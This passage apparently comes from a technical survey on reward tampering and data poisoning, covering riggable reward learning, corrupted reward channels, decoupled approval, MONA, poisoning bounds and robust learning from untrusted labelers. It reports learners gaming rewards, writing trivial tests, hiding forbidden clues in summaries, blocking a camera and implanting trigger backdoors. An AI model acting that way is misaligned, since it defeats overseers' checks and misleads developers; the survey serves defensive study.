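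This counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The developer chooses a default behavior, and the correct reward function is the one the process would have produced if the learner had followed that default. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid. Money is to the north, a stethoscope is to the south, the father is one step to the west and the mother is two steps to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default is to walk to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say.

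| What the learner knows in advance | Ordinary learner, by its own measure | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, while the counterfactual learner goes straight to the money. In the second, the ordinary learner avoids both parents, because not asking leaves it with an even mix of the two goals and it can then collect the money. Free information normally can't hurt a rational learner, but here asking also changes the learner's goal. In the third case, the ordinary learner asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual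 learner makes the longer trip to the mother, which carries a penalty of 0.2.

That 0.2 is the method's only loss in these tests, but the comparison is set up in its favor, since the mother's answer counts as correct only because the developer chose her as the default. The larger drawback is that the developer has to decide so much in advance, including the default and what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A counterfactual learner can therefore use a later correction only as evidence of what people would have said under the default, so a correction can't fix a mistake in the default itself.

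The learner also has to infer the answers people would have given if it weren't present. If its presence reverses some of those answers at random and at a known rate, the learner only needs more feedback, as with randomly flipped labels. But if its presence pushes answers in one direction by an unknown amount, more feedback doesn't solve the problem.

People may also change their minds for good reasons, such as what they learn from using the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI can change. Each definition may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process could be easier to correct while it runs.

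### Corrupted reward channels

Even when the goal is fixed, a learner may be able to reach situations where it observes the wrong reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) mention a program that was supposed to win boat races. It got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

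The first result is a proof that a learner can't be guaranteed to do well if there are no limits on how its rewards can be corrupted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every true reward function has a mirror image, 1 minus the original, that produces the same observations under a matching corruption. As with contaminated data, the learner can't tell the two apart. Whatever it gains under one it loses under the other, so its worst-case regret is at least half the highest possible.

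Limiting the corruption to two situations may not help a learner that observes each situation's reward only while in that situation. With 100 situations, it can still lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step, even if it is a Bayesian learner that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true rewards. After exploring, it settles on the situation that looks best, but in some world that fits all its observations, that situation is worth 0.01 and another is worth 1.

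The learner can do much better if it can check a situation's reward from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really valuable. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. If at most q situations give false reports, the learner can find the true reward of any situation it can observe from one place known to be safe, or by majority vote from more than 2q places. With q = 3, it needs at most seven reports. If all the reports are true, it can stop after four that agree, because at least one must come from an uncorrupted place. One report would be enough if corruption were impossible, so guarding against it multiplies the number of reports needed in this case by q + 1.

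The learner also has to travel to these places. Everitt and colleagues bound the expected time by

4D · A^(2D) · S³

where S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and D is the longest expected travel time between two situations by the best route. With ten situations, two actions and D = 3, this is 768,000 steps. The bound is for a learner that wanders at random, so a better explorer should need far fewer.

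When cross-checking is impossible, a learner can protect itself by optimizing less aggressively. A quantilizing learner picks at random among all situations whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, so it is unlikely to pick one of a few corrupt ones. If good situations are plentiful and 0.1% of all situations are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.968 and the learner loses at most about 0.06 per step. With the same threshold, it loses up to 0.032 per step even when nothing is corrupt, because it accepts situations that are less than the best. If the threshold is instead set for 1% corruption, these losses rise to 0.19 and 0.1. More experience doesn't reduce them.

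Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, an ordinary learner earned an average true reward of 0.009, while a quantilizing learner with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.765. With only one good tile, the same quantilizing learner earned 0.049, or 0.378 with the best of the three thresholds they tried. The method therefore depends heavily on having many good options.

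### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to individual actions. A person rates how good an action would be, including its later consequences, and the learner tries only to maximize the next rating. The learner can still gain by tampering with the ratings. To prevent this, it draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the person to rate the other, and learns only about the one it asked about.

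Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the learner receives. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that a decoupled learner carries out each action half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the rating of whichever action the learner asks about. The learner receives average ratings of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it correctly prefers working.

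The general proof is short. Let k be the action the learner asks about, δ(k) its honest rating and c the amount that tampering adds. The learner changes its policy in proportion to the rating times a term g(k), which points toward making k more likely. Because the action taken and the action asked about are independent, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c)·g(k)] = E[δ(k)·g(k)] + E[c]·E[g(k)]

The average of g(k) is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The second term therefore disappears, and the average update is the same as with honest ratings.

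Tampering still makes individual updates noisier. If honest ratings have a variance of 1, tampering in half of all steps adds 25 to it, so the learner needs 26 times as many ratings to estimate an action's value equally well. Tampering in 1% of steps roughly doubles the number of ratings needed, and tampering in 0.1% raises it by 10%. If the learner never tampers, decoupling adds no variance, because the action it asks about has the same distribution as the action it takes. Uesato and colleagues mention the added noise but don't measure it. They also point out that people may find it harder to rate an action whose results they never see.

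The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings in a given situation by the same amount. This assumption fails if a learner persuades a user that flattery is helpful, because that raises only the ratings of flattery.

Independent draws also don't work for every algorithm. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When its policy favors tampering, it tends both to tamper and to request feedback on tampering, so the inflated ratings go mostly to tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct this by giving more weight to feedback on actions the learner rarely asks about. The corrected version favored the right action at least 80% of the time in 98 of 100 test runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none without decoupling.

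The main experiments used a three-dimensional world in which the learner collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the learner's feedback, and the learner can push the blocks.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, asks about the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
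| Policy gradient, asks about the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. The best decoupled learner tampered no more often, and its return was 7% lower. That gap is only a rough estimate of the loss, because each figure averages two training runs whose returns could differ by almost 1. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from maximizing only the next rating, which removes the reason to seek out chances to tamper later.

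These figures describe learners after roughly 100 million steps, so they don't show how much decoupling slows learning. The ratings came from a program that had already learned the task. A person giving one rating per second without a break would need more than three years to supply roughly 100 million ratings.

### The cost of short-sighted learning

A later paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), examines what a learner loses by ignoring the long-term results of its actions. It trains the learner on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be, so the learner has no incentive to set up a higher reward for itself several steps later.

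In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries. By design, the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid clues about nationality in its summaries. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, so the reward it gave up came from behavior the developers had forbidden.

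The restriction can also exclude good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Letting the overseer see how plans turn out would help in such cases, but it would also let the learner manipulate the feedback again. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the learner again encoded nationality in the summaries' tone. A learner trained with MONA therefore can't use some of the best evidence about which plans work, and MONA still doesn't prevent manipulation that takes a single step, such as a flattering answer.

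The overseer's forecasts also have to be good enough to learn from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares perfect forecasts with learned ones in a grid where a learner can earn extra reward by blocking a camera. Ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. MONA with perfect forecasts never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. With the best learned forecasts, MONA also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, and a learner that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. Heath attributes the low figure mainly to too little training, since that run had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. The figure is therefore not yet a reliable measure of how much imperfect oversight impairs learning.

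## Whether faster learners are easier or harder to manipulate

Many of the defenses so far slow learning down, which suggests that fast learners are easy to mislead. A learner that draws conclusions from a few answers has to give each one a lot of weight, so a few false answers can do a lot of damage. This view is supported by Cheng and colleagues' lemma, under which a learner with low regret on clean feedback is easier to fool. But fast learners may also be harder to manipulate, because they can have answers to spare for checking. If a learner needs only 100 honest answers for a task and the developer has 10,000, it can check them against each other, while a learner that needs all 10,000 has none to spare.

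### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) made the second argument precise in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples for a task, then no learner with N samples can tolerate more than about N/n corrupted ones. With n = 100 and N = 10,000, the limit is on the order of 100.

The formal version of the conjecture concerns one question at a time. The smallest number of clean samples that lets some learner give the most likely correct answer with at least a fixed probability, say 90%, is n. The conjecture is that an adversary who knows how honest data are distributed can make any learner with N samples do no better than guessing by adding and removing, on average, at most a constant times N/n samples. This excludes learners that ignore their data, since nobody can mislead a learner that always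 gives the same answer.

The supporting argument uses total variation distance, as the indistinguishability argument for error floors did. Suppose the right answer depends on whether honest data come from distribution U or V, and the distance between them is t.

1. Pair each sample from U with one from V so that the two differ with probability t. Such a pairing always exists.
2. Among n pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most n·t. If none differs, the learner sees the same data in both cases. It therefore needs at least on the order of 1/t samples to tell U from V.
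3. An adversary can replace each of N samples from U with its partner from V. This changes t·N samples on average, and the result looks exactly like honest data from V.

Step 2 shows only that the learner needs at least about 1/t samples. If it needs about that many, the adversary's t·N changes are about N/n, as conjectured. But some pairs of distributions take about 1/t² samples to tell apart, and t·N is then about N/√n, which is much larger than N/n.

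### Where the conjecture holds

Wang and colleagues give proofs for three kinds of task. In the first, a learner can already sort items into k groups but doesn't know which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k samples, and an adversary can defeat it by swapping two labels throughout, which changes about 2N/k of the N training samples. In the second, the learner has to memorize the answers to m unrelated questions. It needs on the order of m samples, and an adversary can defeat it on a chosen question by deleting the N/m or so samples about that question.

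The third task is to assign an item to the class with the nearest center, when the items in each class follow a normal distribution. The proof shows that a learner needs at least about k/t samples, where k is the number of classes and t is small if the two nearest centers are almost equally close. It also shows that changing a fraction t/k of the data is enough to make any learner fail. But when t is small, a learner actually needs about k/t² clean samples, so the two results don't establish the conjectured limit.

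The limit is too low for noisy comparisons. Suppose a learner has a million answers and picks whichever of two options has more support.

| True support for A | Clean answers needed to pick A 95% of the time (n) | N/n | Flipped answers a simple majority withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | 15,400 | about 100,000 |
| 55% | 268 | 3,700 | about 50,000 |
| 51% | 6,760 | 148 | about 10,000 |

The last column is 6.5 times N/n in the first row and 68 times N/n in the third, and the ratio keeps growing as support gets closer to even. No constant factor can make up for this growth, so the conjecture fails as a general upper limit. When people's choices are inconsistent, learning takes many samples mainly because of random noise. That noise largely cancels in a big data set, so an adversary still has to overcome the whole lead.

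Even where the limit holds, it can be hard to use. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, point out that n is usually unknown and that the conjecture can overstate the damage done by attackers who can only add data. When they added 3% false examples to various data sets, the error of a simple undefended classifier rose by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits and by more than 30 on a collection of emails.

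### Splitting the data and voting

A learner can tolerate at least on the order of N/n false samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a simple way to do this, which is to split the training data into separate parts, train one learner on each, and have the learners vote on every new case.

Suppose 10,000 answers are split evenly among 100 learners, which then vote 80 to 20 for A. A false answer can affect only the learner that trained on it. Even if one false answer is enough to reverse a learner's vote, 29 false answers would still leave A ahead by 51 to 49. The developer can work this out from the votes alone, without knowing which answers are false or what the attacker did. This guarantees only that up to 29 false answers could not have changed the result, and A may still be the wrong choice.

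The drawback is that each learner sees only 1% of the data. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, each learner's typical error is ten times that of a learner trained on everything. Voting averages out some of this error, but it can't correct mistakes that all the learners make because 100 answers are too few to learn from. When attackers can only change labels, *Deep Partition Aggregation* reduces the problem by letting every learner also use all the unlabeled data. Chatbot developers could do the same if they trust the text of the answers and doubt only the picks.

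If a better learner reaches the same 80–20 split with 50 answers, the developer can train 200 of them. The vote is then 160 to 40, and a tie takes 60 false answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They made the learners more data-efficient by training them on altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the new learners matched the old ones' accuracy with half the data, and the vote could withstand roughly twice as many corrupted samples. On GTSRB, they needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote could withstand more than three times as many. Accuracy stayed about the same on both. The new learners also trained for at least three times as many passes over their data, so part of the gain came from extra computation.

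### How finely to split

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that splitting and voting is optimal up to a constant factor against an adversary who knows which case the learner will have to judge and can replace a share η of the data. The result assumes that some rule in the class fits every honest label. The best achievable error is of order d·η, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, that is about 1%. The error grows with d because an adversary who knows the target can use every replacement on one kind of case. A learner with clean data needs a sample size n of roughly d divided by the target error, so the tolerable share is about 1/n, as in the conjecture.

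The method trains each learner on a separate part of the data, with about 1/(7η) samples, or 143 at η = 0.1%, so false samples reach at most about one learner in seven. Smaller parts would make each learner less accurate, and larger parts would leave so few learners that the adversary could reach most of them.

Splitting the training data among more learners doesn't always give more protection. The usual guarantee assumes that one false label can reverse a learner's vote, which is too cautious if each learner is itself hard to mislead. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many flipped labels it takes to reverse each learner's vote, using learners that strongly limit the influence of any single label. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 10 such learners withstood 219 flipped labels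 for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173 for a vote of 1,000. When the limit on influence was weak, using more learners did help.

In some tests, a single learner trained on all the data did better than any vote. One version weights each training label only by how similar its example is to the new case, so it is already a kind of vote among labels. On CIFAR-10, it had guarantees for some images against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the data. Limiting each label's influence this strongly can reduce accuracy on clean data, although the paper reports that accuracy stayed competitive. The calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks.

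Splitting has also worked with language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained 500 copies of a small model on 100 examples each to choose the right software tool for a request. The copies' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. For the median request, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change which tool won the vote. The comparison doesn't show how much splitting reduced accuracy, because it doesn't include a model trained on all 50,000 examples. Answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one processor, though running the copies in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

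They also split human preference data among 20 copies of three chatbot models. The guarantees were much weaker. With one corrupted comparison, the first word or word fragment of the answer was guaranteed to stay the same for 86 to 95% of prompts, but with nine, this fell to between 10 and 46%. In a simulated attack that altered 10% of the data, far more than any guarantee covered, voting still cut the attacker's highest success rate from 49% to 6%. Each copy had seen only a twentieth of the altered comparisons, which may partly explain the drop.

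### Two meanings of "faster"

The two opening arguments are compatible because one concerns the number of samples a task requires and the other concerns an algorithm's step size. The number of samples depends on the task and on what the learner already knows, while the step size determines how far each answer moves the algorithm's current estimate.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and a learner starts with an estimate of 50%. After each answer, it moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward 100% if the person prefers A, or toward 0% if not. With a step of 0.1, its average estimate comes within one percentage point of the true value after 33 answers, but ten false answers in a row then lower the estimate from 80% to 28%. With a step of 0.01, it needs 339 answers, but the same ten false answers lower the estimate only to 72%. For this algorithm, faster learning makes manipulation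 easier.

A running average avoids much of this tradeoff because its step shrinks as answers accumulate. After 33 answers its typical error is 7 points, while the error of the learner with a step of 0.1 levels off at 9. After 10,000 answers, ten lies move the average by less than a tenth of a point. But it also reacts slowly if people really change their minds.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, analyze a learner that can't avoid this tradeoff. They extend the work of Hanneke and colleagues to noisy labels, where no rule fits every label. The learner picks one of m candidate rules at random, with probability proportional to e^(−s·L), where L is the share of training labels the rule gets wrong. A larger s makes the learner follow its data more closely. On average, the chosen rule's training error exceeds the lowest possible by at most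 log(m)/s. An adversary who replaces a share η of the data can change each L by at most η, which shifts the probability of any prediction by at most about s·η/2. The table shows both limits for 1,000 rules and η = 0.1%.

| s | Largest excess training error (percentage points) | Largest shift an adversary can cause (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 46 |

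The best s balances the two and gives an excess error of order √(d·η), up to logarithms. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, that is about 10%, or ten times the error without noise. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner can do substantially better. The learner has to randomize, because an adversary can at least double the error of any learner that doesn't. More data doesn't remove the excess error in the middle column, so a learner that keeps s at 100 as a precaution may still have that error when no one has manipulated the labels.

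A developer who wants both speed and protection should therefore reduce the number of samples the task requires, for example with better features, and keep the influence of each answer small. This works only if the developer keeps collecting as much data as before. If the number of samples required (n) and the number collected (N) both fall by half, the learner can tolerate only as many false answers as before, because N/n is unchanged. Voting doesn't help if the false information is in something all the learners share, such as the model they started from.

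Evidence from language models partly supports the first argument. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) finds that larger models on average learn harmful behavior from poisoned data faster, although one model family is probably an exception. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could implant a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. However, clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they can't counteract the poisoned ones.

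### When people keep correcting the reward model

During RLHF, a chatbot can find answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Some alignment researchers argue that this is mainly a problem of sample efficiency. People label the bad answers, the developer updates the reward model, and training continues until the chatbot finds another weakness. A weak reward model therefore requires extra labels, but it doesn't have to be right about every possible answer, because users only interact with the finished chatbot.

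How many extra labels this takes depends on how well each correction generalizes. Suppose the chatbot can use 20 stylistic tricks in any combination. People have to correct 20 weaknesses if labeling one trick fixes it in every combination, but more than a million if each combination needs its own correction. For ordinary RLHF, critics accept much of the argument, but they worry about cases like the second, where the number of labels grows exponentially. Defenders reply that RLHF already works well commercially and has become more sample-efficient as models have grown.

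The argument also assumes that people recognize bad answers. If an answer is too complex for them to judge, or persuades them that it is good, their labels reinforce the weakness. The same happens if a dishonest labeler supplies the corrections. Labels also have to arrive quickly enough, because a chatbot learning a skill its original model lacked may need so many training steps that it exploits the reward model long before people can correct it.

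The two sides also disagree about the effect of rewards the chatbot earns before it is corrected. A chatbot that has been rewarded for exploiting the reward model might respond to correction by hiding the behavior better, in which case more labels wouldn't undo the harm. Others think these temporary rewards have little effect on its later behavior. One proposal avoids the question by returning the chatbot to an earlier saved version whenever people find that it has exploited the reward model, then repeating that stretch of training with a corrected reward model. This would probably need many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and the difference would directly measure how much extra labeling is needed to make up for a weak reward model.

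## What labeler identities and trusted checks save

False answers create an error floor because a single false answer can look just like an honest one. They are harder to hide if the developer knows which labeler gave each answer, since a labeler who often lies builds up an unusual record.

### Grouping answers by labeler

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider data from many sources, each of which supplies m answers. A fraction ε of the sources can supply any answers they like, even after seeing the honest data. If the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the best achievable error is of order ε/√m, no matter how many sources there are. If the learner doesn't know which source gave each answer, the best achievable error is of order ε.

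Suppose honest labelers pick option A about half the time and each judges 100 comparisons. The share of A picks then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across labelers. A labeler who always picks B has a share of zero and is easy to spot. To avoid detection, liars have to keep their shares close to everyone else's, which limits how far they can move the result. If 10% of all labelers are liars, they can shift the median labeler's share by 0.14 standard deviations, as in the earlier calculation for single readings, which is only about 0.7 percentage points here.

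| Answers per labeler | Error floor if 10% of labelers are bad (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |

The chance error becomes as small as the floor at about 80 labelers giving 100 answers each, or 8,000 answers in total. Replacing the median with Huber's estimator would cut the extra answers needed from 57% to 5%, but raise the floor from 0.7 to about 0.9 points.

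Grouping answers by labeler also protects choices between options. Suppose 60% of honest answers favor A. When answers are anonymous, false ones can erase A's lead once they make up a sixth of the total. When answers are grouped, with 100 per labeler, the median labeler still picks A about 55% of the time even if 40% of labelers always vote for B.

The proved guarantees are weaker than these calculations suggest. Qiao and Valiant's guarantee requires ε to be below 1/900. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a fast algorithm that handles up to 40% bad sources. It looks for a set of answers on which many sources are far from the median source, then deletes some of those sources at random, favoring the most extreme. Each deleted source has at least a 95% chance of being bad. When all sources are honest, the algorithm normally deletes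 none, so it loses almost no learning efficiency. But at 10% contamination and 100 answers per source, the proved bound on the error in A's share is 76 points, which is too large to be useful. In simulations with up to 49% bad sources, the algorithm did nearly as well as a method given the identities of the bad sources.

A labeler's many answers help only if they are about the same topic. If only five of each labeler's 100 comparisons are about medicine, a liar can lie about those five and answer the other 95 honestly. The floor for medical questions is then about 3 points, the same as if each labeler had given only five answers.

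### When honest people disagree

Honest labelers don't all draw their answers from the same distribution. Qiao and Valiant show that if their distributions can differ from the target by up to η, the floor rises by an amount of order η, however many answers each person gives. Suppose people's true shares for A follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 10% bad labelers, the floor is then 2.9 points at 100 answers each and 2.8 points at 1,000, so the extra 900 answers per person barely help. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that when a model is trained across many computers, some of them malicious, no meaningful guarantee is possible without a limit on how much the honest participants differ.

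When labelers disagree, it is also hard to tell a sincere minority from an attack. Suppose 90% of labelers pick A 60% of the time and the other 10% always pick B. If the second group are saboteurs, A's true support is 60%. If they are sincere, it is 54%. The answers are identical in both cases, so the learner can't tell from them whether to remove the group. Wrongly removing or keeping it puts the estimate off by six points.

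Common spam filters often remove genuine annotators who disagree with the rest instead of removing spammers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three of these filters on two data sets where other checks had already identified the spammers. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other survey answers from 207 people, 40 of them spammers. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of the annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A filter that removes people for disagreeing can easily miss a spammer who always gives the most common answer.

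The choice of filter can change what a model learns about harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many of the removed answers were never real preferences. The reversals alone don't show which verdicts were right.

Knowing who gave each answer can also help a learner represent people who disagree. Suppose 75% of people prefer A by 1 unit of reward and 25% prefer B by 4. A wins 55% of the comparisons, although B has the higher average reward. A would also win 55% if everyone preferred it by 0.2, so a learner can't tell from pooled answers which option has the higher average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves in general that a learner can't recover the ranking by average reward without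 information about the annotators. With several answers from each person, the learner could distinguish these two cases, because in the first some people pick A 73% of the time and the others almost never do.

If the developer also knows which group each labeler belongs to, a learner can treat disagreement between groups as real and disagreement within a group as noise. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested this on simulated data with an 80–20 split between two groups and five labels per item. The method recovered most of the minority's true labels but was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and the minority's accuracy fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from zero to 25%. With five randomly assigned labelers per item, about a third of the items have no minority label. Averaging five minority labels per item would take 25 labels per item, unless the developer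 assigned minority labelers deliberately. The method also relies on knowing the groups correctly, so attackers who register as members of a small group could outvote its real members.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns a small set of reward functions from the whole population, then describes each person as a weighted mix of them, which takes few labels per person. If the usual rate applies, learning a new person's mix of five functions should take about a twentieth as many comparisons as learning their weights on 100 features. Someone with unusual tastes gets an unusual mix, so the developer doesn't have to discard their answers.

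### Estimating each labeler's reliability

Many platforms check workers with questions whose answers are known, but preference questions often have no correct answer. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate each worker's reliability from the comparisons themselves. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each worker, which is 1 for a reliable worker, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for one who reverses every preference. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating these numbers.

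Shejole and colleagues tested the new method on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The gain was probably small because the data's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the ordinary fit became much less accurate, while the new method's accuracy fell far less. In simulations without adversaries, methods of this kind lost some accuracy when data were sparse, because they must estimate more from the same answers.

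The convergence proof requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of workers times the number of items. For the face data that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons available, so the proof does not cover the good results there. Reversing all the rewards and all the reliability numbers in the model leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the learner has to assume that most workers are honest or use information from a trusted source to check.

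For language models, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each annotator confuses a preference for one answer with a tie or with the opposite preference. They then infer each pair's most likely true label and drop the ties. This raised the share of dropped pairs from 12% to 29% in one data set and from 12% to 32% in another, leaving about a fifth fewer pairs for training. The models still did better in most tests. With one base model and training method, for example, the win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, though with another base model it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. None of these tests included deliberate attackers, and some of the dropped pairs may be questions on which people sincerely disagree.

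The method couldn't score annotators reliably if they had labeled only a few pairs. One of the two data sets didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers had to use each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in for identity. Many public preference data sets also don't identify annotators, so their users can't apply the method properly.

### Repeated labels and ranking with bad voters

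A developer can also ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. If 10% of labelers always lie and honest people all agree, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time, but this takes five times as many labels. Repetition helps less when honest people are inconsistent. If each honest labeler picks A 73% of the time, a majority of five honest labelers picks A 88% of the time. With 10% liars, the majority picks A only 78% of the time.

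*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies how to rank many items when some voters are "Byzantine", meaning they can vote in any way and coordinate. Its algorithm has a group of voters compare one item with several others. For every way of dividing the other items into two sets, it checks whether suspiciously many voters lean the same way, and removes them if so. Voters with odd opinions can stay if those opinions don't lean the same way.

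Rank-Centrality, a standard ranking method, needs only a constant number of votes on each compared pair when everyone is honest. The robust version needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, and its guarantee requires many more votes as the share of dishonest voters approaches half. With 1,000 items, it requires at least 390 votes per pair if 10% of voters are dishonest and at least 6,200 if 40% are. If half or more are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee a good ranking, because the honest and dishonest voters could swap roles without changing the data.

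The experiments used far fewer votes. With 200 items and 100 votes per pair, 30% of voters could make Rank-Centrality's ranking almost random by reversing every preference. The robust algorithm's estimated scores had about half as much error as Rank-Centrality's. But Datar and colleagues had to loosen the robust algorithm's thresholds for these tests, because with the thresholds from the proof it would behave exactly like Rank-Centrality unless there were more than 10²¹ items.

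### A few trusted answers

A small set of trusted answers is sometimes enough on its own. About 80 of them estimate a single share near 50% with a typical error of 5.6 points. This equals the floor for anonymous answers when 10% may be false, meaning the error that remains however many are collected. A developer would need about 5,100 trusted answers to match the floor for labelers who give 100 answers each, which is 0.7 points.

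Trusted answers are most valuable when honest people are a minority. If labelers fall into three equally large groups that contradict each other and only one is honest, nothing in the data shows which one. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) therefore use list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which must be accurate. If a share α of the data is honest, the data can contain at most 1/α separate groups that large, so the list can contain about 1/α answers.

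Trusted answers then pick a candidate from the list, and the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With 20% honest data and five candidates, three well-chosen questions could be enough if trusted people never erred. But real preferences are noisier, and it takes about 65 trusted answers to distinguish a candidate that predicts 60% support for A from one that predicts 40%, however large the untrusted data set is.

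The chosen candidate may still be inaccurate. When the task is to estimate an average, its error is of order σ/√α, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest data and α is the honest fraction. At α = 20%, σ/√α is more than two standard deviations. Collecting several answers from each labeler reduces the spread. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) combines this with a list of candidates to learn weights from users who may mostly be dishonest. An earlier method needed a number of answers per user proportional to 1/α, so it needed five times as many when 10% of users were honest as when 50% were. The paper's goal is a fast method that needs far fewer.

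Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small the honest group can be when each person answers r yes-or-no questions and honest people err with probability p. Trusted answers can recover nearly all the correct answers if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

The r answers can form 2^r patterns. Above this threshold, the correct pattern appears with frequency greater than 1/2^r, so at least one wrong pattern must appear with frequency less than 1/2^r, and the learner can rule it out. Below the threshold, the dishonest majority can make every pattern equally common, so the data contain no information.

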